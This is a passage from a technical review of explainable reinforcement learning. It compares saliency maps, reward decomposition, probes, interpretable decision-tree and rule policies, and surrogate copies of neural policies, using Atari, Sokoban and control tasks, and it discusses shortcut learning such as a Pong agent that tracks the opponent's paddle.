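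People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). To separate the two effects, the researchers compared everyone who saw a given explanation with everyone who did not. Reward bars had a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.012), but saliency maps did not by the usual standard (p = 0.086). The reported statistics imply that the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores and the maps for about 2%.

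The agent had unexpectedly learned to predict large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. The reward bars also seem to have been better at revealing this, since only eight participants noticed it and all eight had seen the bars. In contrast, 15 participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the 15 by chance.

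Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the agent's choices. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and no group did better than guessing when the agent's choice was counter-intuitive. On three decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. Anderson and colleagues think the amount of information overwhelmed some participants.

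People's understanding also depends on which moments they see. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, showed videos of three Ms. Pac-Man agents to 133 people recruited online. One agent learned from the normal game score, another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

Half of the participants saw randomly chosen moments from the games. The others saw a strategy summary, a selection of varied moments when the choice of action matters most. The researchers measured how much the choice mattered by the gap between the agent's highest and second-highest estimates of the return. Some people in each half also saw a saliency map drawn over the video. Participants chose the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and picked the better player in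 three pairs of agents.

| Average result | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Key moments | Key moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for choosing important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better player picked | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for describing the strategy | not reported | not reported | 1.50 | 2.13 |

Showing key moments improved people's choice of objects both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). Without maps, it also helped people pick the better player (p = 0.014). None of the improvements from maps was statistically significant. The closest to significance were the rise from 54% to 65% in picking the better player (p = 0.062) and the improvement in descriptions of the strategy (p = 0.088).

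Maps may have done some harm. When people saw random moments, adding maps halved their score for choosing important objects. The researchers appear to have tested only for improvements, so they did not report whether this drop could be due to chance.

The participants' comments suggest one reason for the weak results. Fewer than a third of the explanations they gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, agents that had not yet learned which information mattered had widely spread bright areas, and some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information. A few participants with AI experience seemed to benefit from the maps when they compared agents, but only 17 of them did that task.

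A more basic problem is that the maps may not have shown the agents' goals. They mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man for all three agents, including the one trained only to eat power pills. People who saw the maps were more likely to mention this area, which suggests they read the maps correctly, but they were no better at identifying each agent's goal. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not focus on the objects it is pursuing the way a person would.

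Reward bars show something about an agent's goals because they split its expected return by type of reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined them with strategy summaries in Pac-Man and a motorway driving game. The bars helped people judge what the agents preferred in both games, while the summaries helped only in Pac-Man. The disadvantage of reward bars is that the designer has to separate the rewards into meaningful types and train the agent to predict each one.

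Attribution did poorly in the most direct recent test of whether people can identify an agent's goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people to match explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents to one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. The saliency maps came from SARFA, a method that tries to highlight only features that are relevant to the chosen action but not to the alternatives. *Explain Your Move*, which introduced SARFA in 2019, had reported that people found SARFA's maps of chess positions easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

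With these maps, participants identified the correct goal 22.5% of the time, compared with the 25% they would get by guessing. For every goal, the most popular answer was wrong, so they were not simply choosing at random. For example, they tended to think the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots, and the agent trying to survive was after energy pills and ghosts. The maps therefore seem to have given people a definite but usually false impression of each agent.

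The maps may still have been faithful. An agent that flees from ghosts and one that hunts them both need the ghosts' positions, so a faithful map could be bright in the same places for both. Some newer user studies, including the one by Qian and colleagues, have moved from maps to policies that people can read.

### Does it help if a map looks human?

An attribution map is easy to believe when it highlights what a person would look at. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how closely agents' maps resemble human attention. They used eye-tracking data from expert players to build a model that predicts where a person would look in a given frame of an Atari game, then compared its predictions with perturbation maps of agents trained on six games.

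The maps became more human-like with training, as their average correlation with the predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. During training, this resemblance rose and fell closely with the agent's score, with an average correlation of 0.81. Five agents trained from different random starting points also produced very similar maps (0.92).

An agent with a human-like map does not necessarily play for human-like reasons. The map's resemblance to human maps and the agent's score both rise with training, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other. The agent may also use the information differently than a person would.

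Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life in each of five games. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like in these frames than in ordinary ones. In one frame, the Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted both Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, as the predicted human gaze did, and the agent then ran into the ghost. A viewer who saw only the map would probably have expected the agent to escape.

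Guo and colleagues interpret such cases as good perception followed by a bad decision. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like before a mistake, which they interpret as a failure to notice something important. Both readings are plausible, but they are inferences from maps. The agent that hit the ghost may have depended on the ghost's pixels without having learned that ghosts are dangerous.

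An attribution map can be correct even if it looks unlike human gaze. Some Breakout agents trained to give great weight to distant rewards depended on the display of remaining lives, which people rarely look at, perhaps because they remember how many lives they have.

A map's resemblance to human gaze is therefore evidence that it is plausible, but not that it is faithful. There is some reason to think the perturbation maps are faithful, because they measure the effect of changing the input, but this reason would hold even if they looked nothing like human gaze. Guo and colleagues cite Atrey and colleagues' warning and suggest comparing the maps with human gaze to find unusual states for further experiments.

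### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

A map of an agent's inputs, however faithful, cannot show some facts about the agent's strategy, such as a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

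The agent had no built-in simulator with which to try out moves. Its network keeps a memory of 32 numbers for each square of the 8 × 8 board in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move. The researchers suspected that the memory held a plan, so they looked for two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game, and from which direction
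- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict these facts from the 32 numbers for a single square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, even though the board had not changed.

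A probe can find information that the network never uses. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could read the requested object from the activity of robot policies that picked up a different one. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and checked whether the agent followed the new one. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for every answer it can give, and adding these weights to a square's memory makes the network represent that answer more strongly:

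new memory = old memory + weights for the chosen answer

The levels were designed with a short route and a longer one, and the agent normally took the short one. Each intervention added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. It counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Success of the intervention, by layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
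|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence about strategy than a map could provide, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour over many moves and it usually happened. They blocked the short route again at every step, so part of the effect could come from repeatedly discouraging the agent from entering those squares. But they stopped encouraging the long route once the agent, or the box, had taken its first step along it, and the agent had to complete the rest by itself.

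Bush and colleagues did not use attribution because its results can depend on subjective interpretation, a problem they cite from Atrey and colleagues. More basically, attribution would not have been enough because an attribution map gives each square one number for its influence on the next move, which cannot represent "a box will leave this square to the left in ten moves". A square might be bright because the agent plans to cross it, because it plans to avoid it, or because a wall there rules out another route.

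Two different plans can also begin with the same move. Suppose an agent must move up before it can push a box left or right. An attribution map for the move up may not show which way the agent plans to push the box. Maps for later moves might help, but by then the agent would already be carrying out the plan.

Shapley values of the action are identical for any two agents that choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every possible situation, even if one searches for a route and the other looks up its move in an enormous table. This is because the calculation uses only the policy's inputs and outputs. Attention weights could differ between the two agents, since they come from inside the network, but they would show how much information moves between places, not whether that information describes the present board or a future push.

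Probes share an important limitation with the hint-pixel experiment, because in both cases the researchers had to know what to look for. This is fairly easy in Sokoban, where a plan consists of moves between squares and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. It would be much harder to guess how a robot arm's network might represent a plan to open a drawer. The evidence that the Sokoban agent follows its plans is also stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them and rejects bad ones, which comes mainly from watching the decoded arrows change in selected examples.

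## What does an intrinsically interpretable policy show that attributions do not?

An intrinsically interpretable policy shows the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, for every input it could receive. A reader can therefore spot a mistake in the rule before the agent meets a situation where the mistake matters. This only works if the rule is short enough to read and its inputs mean something to the reader. Short rules can also collect much less reward than neural networks.

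### Two trees behind the same scores

A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of questions. Each question usually compares one feature with a threshold, and the answer leads to another question or to an action. The car with two sensors that always agree and the policy that acts when two bits differ had identical conditional Shapley values, 0.25 for each input. As trees, they are easy to tell apart:

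```
Two sensors (depth one)      Differing bits (depth two)

Sensor 1 = 1?                Bit 1 = 1?
  yes: brake                   yes: Bit 2 = 1?
  no:  coast                          yes: don't act
                                      no:  act
                               no:  Bit 2 = 1?
                                      yes: act
                                      no:  don't act
```

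An engineer can see from the first tree that the car ignores sensor 2. The tree also shows what the car would do in states the agent never visits. For example, if sensor 1 failed and read 0 while sensor 2 read 1, the car would coast.

The trees leave out some things that other explanations include. The first tree does not show that the sensors always agree, because that is a fact about the environment. Neither tree shows why training produced this rule, or whether an action raises the return, which depends on what happens next.

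### How to train a tree by trial and error

Neural networks learn through many small parameter changes guided by gradients. This method is hard to apply to a decision tree, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action. Many researchers therefore train something else first, such as a neural network or a "soft" tree that follows all its branches at once to different degrees, and then convert it to an ordinary tree.

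Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, describe a method called SYMPOL that trains an ordinary tree directly. Each question has a learned score for every feature and uses the feature with the highest score. It then computes:

answer = round(σ(feature − threshold)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An answer of 1 leads down one branch and 0 down the other. For example, if the speed is 12 and the threshold is 10, σ(2) is 0.88, which rounds to 1. The agent always acts on the rounded answer, so it follows a single path through the tree. When the training algorithm calculates gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. This slope shows that raising the threshold would move 0.88 towards 0.5, where the answer flips. The method handles the choice of feature in a similar way.

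SYMPOL can use standard training algorithms, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents as its main conceptual difference from earlier methods that learn readable policies directly. A separate neural network estimates returns during training, but the agent doesn't need it to choose actions. Changing a question near the top of the tree can redirect most states at once, so Marton and colleagues collect increasing amounts of experience between updates to keep training stable.

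One of their trees drives a car out of a valley whose sides are too steep to climb directly. Its main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so the car rocks back and forth until it is fast enough to reach the top. A saliency map could show that velocity matters, but it would look much the same for a policy that accelerated against the car's motion.

### A tree that leaves out the goal

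Marton and colleagues also used a tree to find a fault that the agent's return did not reveal. In the grid world DistShift, the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and the agent solved the task consistently. But its tree amounted to following a wall and avoiding lava, with no rule for finding the goal.

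They concluded that the agent had not learned the intended task. When they tested this by moving the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and walking into it. The retrained agent solved the randomised version.

Neural policies failed in the same way when the positions changed, but people could not have foreseen this by reading their parameters. The tree let people make a prediction about situations the agent had never met, and a claim about strategy needs that kind of evidence. Testing the prediction was still worthwhile, because people can misjudge the combined effect of a set of rules over many steps.

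### Logic rules

A logic rule can refer to objects and the relations between them. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that X is connected to Z if there is an edge from X to Y and another from Y to Z. The letters can stand for any objects, so a single rule covers many situations.

Ma and colleagues trained an agent on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and then go through a door. They supplied the locations and relations such as "has this object" and "this key opens this door". Their method could express a rule like this:

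move(player, door) ← has(player, key) and opens(key, door)

The method stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every object. Multiplying two tables chains the relations, so a link from player to key and a link from key to door produce a link from player to door. The network learns which relations to combine in chains of up to four steps.

The policy chooses relations with attention weights, then passes the result through another small network before selecting an action. Ma and colleagues call the policy intrinsically interpretable because they can extract the rules that attention selects. Those rules are only part of the computation, so the usual doubts about attention weights apply here too.

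### Programs that choose between skills

A policy can also be a short computer program. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, use one in a system called NEXUS. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that rescues divers, fights enemies and has to surface for air. The NEXUS program works roughly like this:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
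2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, go for the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A language model can draft such a program from the game's manual, and people then check and correct it. The program selects one of three skills, each a neural network trained on its own reward, and the selected skill steers the submarine. A reader can learn from the program why the agent is trying to surface, but not why it just moved left.

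A skill's name may not match what the network has learned. "Rescue divers" describes the reward used in training, but a network could earn that reward through a shortcut, like the car that brakes when the dashboard light comes on. Emunds and colleagues limit their claims to why the program selects a skill and what the skill's training rewards.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, all the information that reaches the final decision has to pass through named quantities, such as the position of a ball. An attention bottleneck also restricts what reaches the policy, but what it lets through may have no clear meaning. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari agents called SCoBots that work in three stages:

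1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen and their properties, including their current and previous positions.
2. Functions chosen by people calculate relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. An action selector receives these numbers and chooses an action.

Delfosse and colleagues train the action selector as a small neural network, then convert it to a decision tree. Because the inputs have names, people can read the tree and remove any object or relation they think the agent should not use.

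### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found an unexpected rule when they inspected a SCoBot that played Pong. In the state they examined, the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and seemed to largely ignore the ball.

This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

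Importance maps of neural agents had not revealed this. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect of an agent that plays well. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it in the game. The scores of both the neural agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play.

The maps may have been accurate, since an agent can depend on all three objects and still be unable to play without one of them. But the maps could not show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The SCoBot's tree showed the exact relation it used, which made the rule look odd enough to investigate.

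To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The retrained agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the change.

### Later tests of the shortcut

Hiding the opponent masks part of the screen, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar image. Freezing the opponent after it returns the ball is a better test, because every object stays visible and only the link between the opponent and the ball is broken. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced modified Atari games for tests like this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the frozen opponent to test six kinds of neural agent. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, in a game played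 to 21.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The change doesn't seem to make the game harder, because people who had practised on the normal version did better on the modified one. The sixth agent, IMPALA, lost only about three points, so agents don't always learn the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may help, but they did not isolate the cause.

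Maps of agents in training are consistent with the shortcut but do not establish it. In custom versions of Pong, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that attention moved from the score display to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own. The maps would look the same whether an agent attended to the opponent to find a gap to shoot through or to work out where the ball is.

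Policies with readable inputs can learn shortcuts too. These shortcuts are easier to find in a readable policy, but someone still has to look for them. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on modified versions of 17 games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, but still did much worse in many games whose rules or dynamics had changed.

### How much return do readable policies give up?

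The loss of return depends heavily on the task. Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL's trees with neural policies trained for the same number of steps. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Task | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −80 | −72 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −323 | −191 |
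| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | −57 | 241 |
| DoorKey (grid world) | 0.959 | 0.963 |
| LavaGap, larger version (grid world) | 0.953 | 0.760 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on several tasks and did better on one, but they did far worse at landing a spacecraft. Marton and colleagues note that trees suit categorical environments better than those governed by physical relationships. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs many tests to approximate a rule such as "fire the engine if the speed is more than twice the height".

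In Atari games, how SCoBots compare with neural agents depends on how long the neural agents train. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as neural agents on nine games after 20 million frames. In Asterix, for example, guided SCoBots scored 5,043 and neural agents scored 2,127. But Blüml and colleagues trained neural agents with the same algorithm for 200 million frames, and those agents scored 8,588 in Asterix.

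Return can also be a poor measure of what is lost by using a readable policy. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey, but an agent can score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. SCoBots that received an extra reward for moving towards the joey scored 4,050 and completed the level. Blüml and colleagues' neural agents scored 13,525 in the normal game but zero when the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, even though removing them made the climb safe.

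More recently, Emunds and colleagues found that NEXUS was competitive with neural agents in Seaquest and Kangaroo, and better at goals from the games' manuals, such as rescuing divers. This suggests that a policy's top level can be readable without much loss of return. It does not show that a fully readable policy could perform as well, because NEXUS leaves detailed control to neural networks.

### Dependence on the object detector

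A concept bottleneck depends on accurate object positions. Delfosse and colleagues took these from the game's memory, so they were nearly perfect. They also trained agents with a 5% chance of missing an object and random position errors of about three pixels. These agents learned about as well as those trained without errors in every game except Kangaroo. But they chose actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show how well the trees would perform with the same errors. A small error could push an input across a tree's threshold and abruptly change the action.

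The trees also relied more than the neural selectors on people choosing the right relations. Removing relations such as distance and speed harmed the trees in six of the nine games, but significantly affected the neural selectors in only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, but a tree that compares single features with thresholds cannot do so directly. Some information is also hard to express as a list of objects; Delfosse and colleagues give the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as an example.

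With a real camera, the detector would probably be a neural network that makes errors. If it put a pedestrian in the wrong place, the tree would show clearly how that position led to the wrong action, but not why the detector got the position wrong. Anyone investigating the mistake would also have to explain the detector, and might need attribution to do it.

### When a readable policy is hard to read

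SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, counting both questions and actions. Marton and colleagues contrast them with the 1,000-node trees of an earlier method, VIPER, which were better suited to checking by computer than to reading. A balanced tree with 1,000 nodes has about 500 endpoints, but reaching any of them takes only about nine questions. A person could therefore trace one decision fairly easily and still have little idea how the agent behaves overall.

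Even much smaller policies can be confusing. Emunds and colleagues print three policies from earlier work on interpretable agents:

- **A SCoBots tree for Pong** has about 30 questions. Four of them lead to the same action whatever the answer. Several subtract a horizontal position from a vertical one, such as the ball's horizontal position from the height of the agent's paddle, which has no obvious meaning.
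- **A set of formulas for Pong**, from a method called INSIGHT, uses more than 20 terms to score one way of moving down. The largest coefficient on the ball's position is 0.15, while one on the opponent's position is −2.8. A careful reader might suspect the opponent shortcut, but the terms overlap too much to be sure.
- **A set of logic rules for Seaquest**, from a method called NUDGE, has 16 rules with 46 conditions. Each rule is easy to understand, but the rules for dodging an enemy upwards and downwards have identical conditions. The printed rules therefore don't tell us which way the submarine will go.

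Emunds and colleagues calculate that NUDGE checks an average of 23.56 conditions per decision, compared with 2.5 to 3 for the top level of NEXUS. The average weights every path through the rules equally, however often the agent uses it, and leaves out the neural skills. They have not yet tested whether people understand NEXUS agents better. In one version of NEXUS, several conditions can hold at once and a learned network chooses among the permitted skills, so even the top level is only partly readable.

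A short tree can also be hard to interpret if its inputs have no names. Qian and colleagues fit trees to 16 features that a neural network computes from Atari frames. A reader can answer a question such as "Is feature 7 above 0.3?" without learning what on the screen matters. A saliency map for feature 7 might help, but the reader would still have to guess what the bright pixels mean.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

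The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell whether the case in front of them is in the other 10%.

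Rudin also argues that saliency maps show which parts of the input a network uses but not how it uses them. The Pong maps had this limitation. She disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

The argument about faithfulness works best against explanations that imitate a model. A Shapley value measures a defined quantity rather than imitating the policy, and it can be exactly correct even if people draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

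Another reply is that the models Rudin prefers are not always readable. Zachary Lipton had already argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a large decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the printed Pong policies support this point. This is a reason not to call every tree interpretable, but it doesn't count against using a small tree that people can follow.

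The argument about accuracy is harder to settle for agents. Rudin made it mainly for data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. CartPole has such features, and a tree matched the neural network there. LunarLander's features also have clear meanings, but the tree did much worse. A good small tree for LunarLander may still exist. SYMPOL may have failed to find one because trees are hard to train.

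Rudin's advice also has a practical limit. People often have to investigate an agent that already exists, such as a robot policy that works from camera images, and they may have no readable policy that performs as well. But for a new agent with a few named inputs, it seems sensible to train a small tree first and check how much return it loses.

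## Does an interpretable copy explain the original policy?

A readable copy can match a neural policy's actions and return yet misrepresent how the network chooses those actions. Researchers make such a copy, called a surrogate policy, by training a small tree or formula to choose the same actions as the network. They usually report its return and its fidelity, the share of states in which it and the network choose the same action. Neither figure measures whether the two policies depend on the same inputs. The problem largely disappears if people use the copy to control the agent rather than to explain the network.

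### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to fit a tree to recordings of the states it visits and the actions it chooses, but this often fails because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the recordings don't cover. Suppose a neural policy for the braking car always slows down early. Its recordings contain no state in which the car is five metres from a pedestrian and still moving fast. A tree that brakes slightly late will reach that state, and nothing in its training determines what it does there.

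A 2011 method called DAGGER avoids this by letting the copy act during training. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains, it repeatedly runs the current copy and retrains it on both the new and the earlier data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapt this idea in a method called VIPER, which also uses the network's estimate of the return that would follow each action:

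1. The network plays several episodes. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. The network labels every state reached with the action it would choose there.
3. VIPER adds these labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action could be costly.
5. It fits a new tree to this training set and starts the next round.
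6. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The chance of drawing a state in step 4 is proportional to its weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows the network from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then follows the network. On an empty road, coasting might lead to a return of 10 and braking to 9, which gives a weight of 1. With a pedestrian ahead, braking might lead to 8 and coasting to −92, for a weight of 100. Because the weight depends on the worst available action, VIPER also gives high weight to states with a disastrous option that any tree would be unlikely to choose.

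Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why counting agreements is not enough to judge a copy. The agent starts in the middle, with 99 squares on each side. A turning just before the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end gives 299.5. The network goes left and takes the turning. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but it misses the turning and gets nothing. One that always goes right gets 299.5, even though it agrees with the network in only one of the 100 squares it visits.

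In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that VIPER needed far smaller decision trees than DAGGER: 769 nodes rather than 7,967 to match the network's perfect score of 21, and 127 rather than 3,459 to score 20. They also prove a limit on how much return a copy can lose, but the proof covers a more general algorithm and does not extend to decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

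The size of the tree depends on the task. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart, but a tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the copy will perform badly if no tree approximates the network well.

### SILVER: Shapley values choose the training states

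Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values for individual states do not let people reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour. Their method, SILVER, uses the scores to build a readable policy:

1. It calculates the Shapley values of the features in each recorded state, using the conditional definition, and treats them as a list of numbers called a Shapley vector.
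2. It sorts the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. It looks for boundary points, which are vectors about equally far from the centres of two clusters.
4. It looks up the states that produced those vectors.
5. It fits a linear formula to these states, which becomes the border between the two actions.

Li and colleagues tested SILVER on networks trained with three standard algorithms, called DQN, PPO and A2C. One task was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. For the PPO network, SILVER produced this formula:

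f = −0.193 × position − 0.523 × velocity − angle − angular velocity + 0.0014

The copy pushes the cart left if f is above zero and right otherwise. If the pole leans right and is falling further, its angle and angular velocity are positive. Unless the cart's position and velocity outweigh them, f is negative and the copy pushes the cart right, back under the pole. All three copies reached the maximum score of 500 over ten episodes.

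In MountainCar, the valley-driving task from the previous section, the copies of the PPO and A2C networks scored higher than the originals, and the copy of the DQN network scored slightly lower. All three copies scored more consistently than the originals. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants a good controller. But a copy that outperforms its original must behave differently from it somewhere, so the higher scores are evidence against its accuracy as an explanation.

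The MountainCar formulas also show how easily people could misread a simple policy. For the A2C network, the formula is f = 0.003 × position − velocity − 0.12, and the car accelerates to the right unless f is above zero. In the standard version of the task, the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so f would always be negative, and the car would keep accelerating to the right and never get out of the valley. The copy did get out, so the inputs had presumably been rescaled, and a reader would need to know the scaling to use the formula.

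### What does the Shapley step add?

In SILVER, the Shapley values determine which states the formula is fitted to, but it is unclear whether they pick better states than a simpler method. Li and colleagues prove that a boundary separates the Shapley vectors of different actions. With two actions, this follows from the efficiency axiom, because a state's Shapley values add up to the number of the chosen action minus the average. If the actions are numbered 0 and 1 and the average is 0.5, every total is either −0.5 or 0.5.

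By the same proof, every state is equally far from the boundary, so this distance can't show which states are borderline. SILVER instead uses the distance to the cluster centres, but the proof does not establish that the network is close to switching actions at a state midway between two centres. Li and colleagues do not compare SILVER with the more direct method of picking states where the network gives both actions nearly equal probability.

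*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends the method to Atari games, where a state can lie near several clusters at once. It selects one boundary state for each pair of actions, then runs the network on that state to find the correct label. The copies therefore learn from only 36 states in Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18.

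ReShap, a later method from some of the same researchers, no longer selects training states. Qian and colleagues run the network for 1,000 episodes, record every state and action, and fit the copies to all of them. They also calculate Shapley values, but these are "not used to sub-select the training states" or to weight them, so the copies would be the same without the Shapley calculation.

In CartPole, Qian and colleagues found that ReShap's linear copies performed about as well as SILVER's, so choosing states by Shapley value did not appear to help, at least on this easy task.

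The scores might still help to explain the network, but in the Atari games they are for unnamed features. For example, feature 12 contributed most to a Ms. Pac-Man policy, but the researchers can't say what the feature represents.

The scores are more useful in LunarLander, where the features have names. Vertical speed had the highest score for all three networks, but the linear copy of the DQN network multiplies it by only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for height. This suggests that the copy does not use vertical speed as the network does, and the copy landed very badly. Comparing the scores with a copy's coefficients could be an easy way to check the copy, although Qian and colleagues do not use the scores for this purpose.

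### Fidelity and return can disagree

Qian and colleagues compared three kinds of copy. The decision trees work like those in the previous section. Logistic regression gives each action its own weighted sum of the features and picks the action with the highest total. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it, which makes little sense when the numbers are only labels. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's.

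| Game and original network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

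The trees did very well in the Atari games but lost between 18% and 54% of the return in LunarLander. ReShap trains its copies only on states that the network visited, the approach VIPER was designed to improve on. The linear copies collapsed in LunarLander, which Qian and colleagues attribute to small errors that accumulate until the lander crashes. Training the copies on states they reached themselves might have helped, though a linear formula may be too crude for this task anyway.

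The DQN results for LunarLander show that fidelity can be a poor guide to return. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states but earned less than half of the network's return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states and earned nearly twice the network's return. The same pattern appears in the earlier Atari paper, where one copy with 82.9% fidelity performed poorly and another with 54.7% fidelity did better than its original.

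Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a controller, but fidelity is more relevant to explaining the network, because a copy that earns twice the network's return is a different policy.

High fidelity can also be trivial. The A2C network for Ms. Pac-Man chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its "tree" is a single instruction to choose action 8. Qian and colleagues rightly treat this result as uninformative, and the table above omits it and a similar one for RoadRunner.

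Readers also need to check whether the reported scores are for the printed tree. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut down to three levels but report the return and fidelity of the full trees. A person who follows the printed tree may therefore get a different action from the one the full tree would choose.

### Can people follow the copy?

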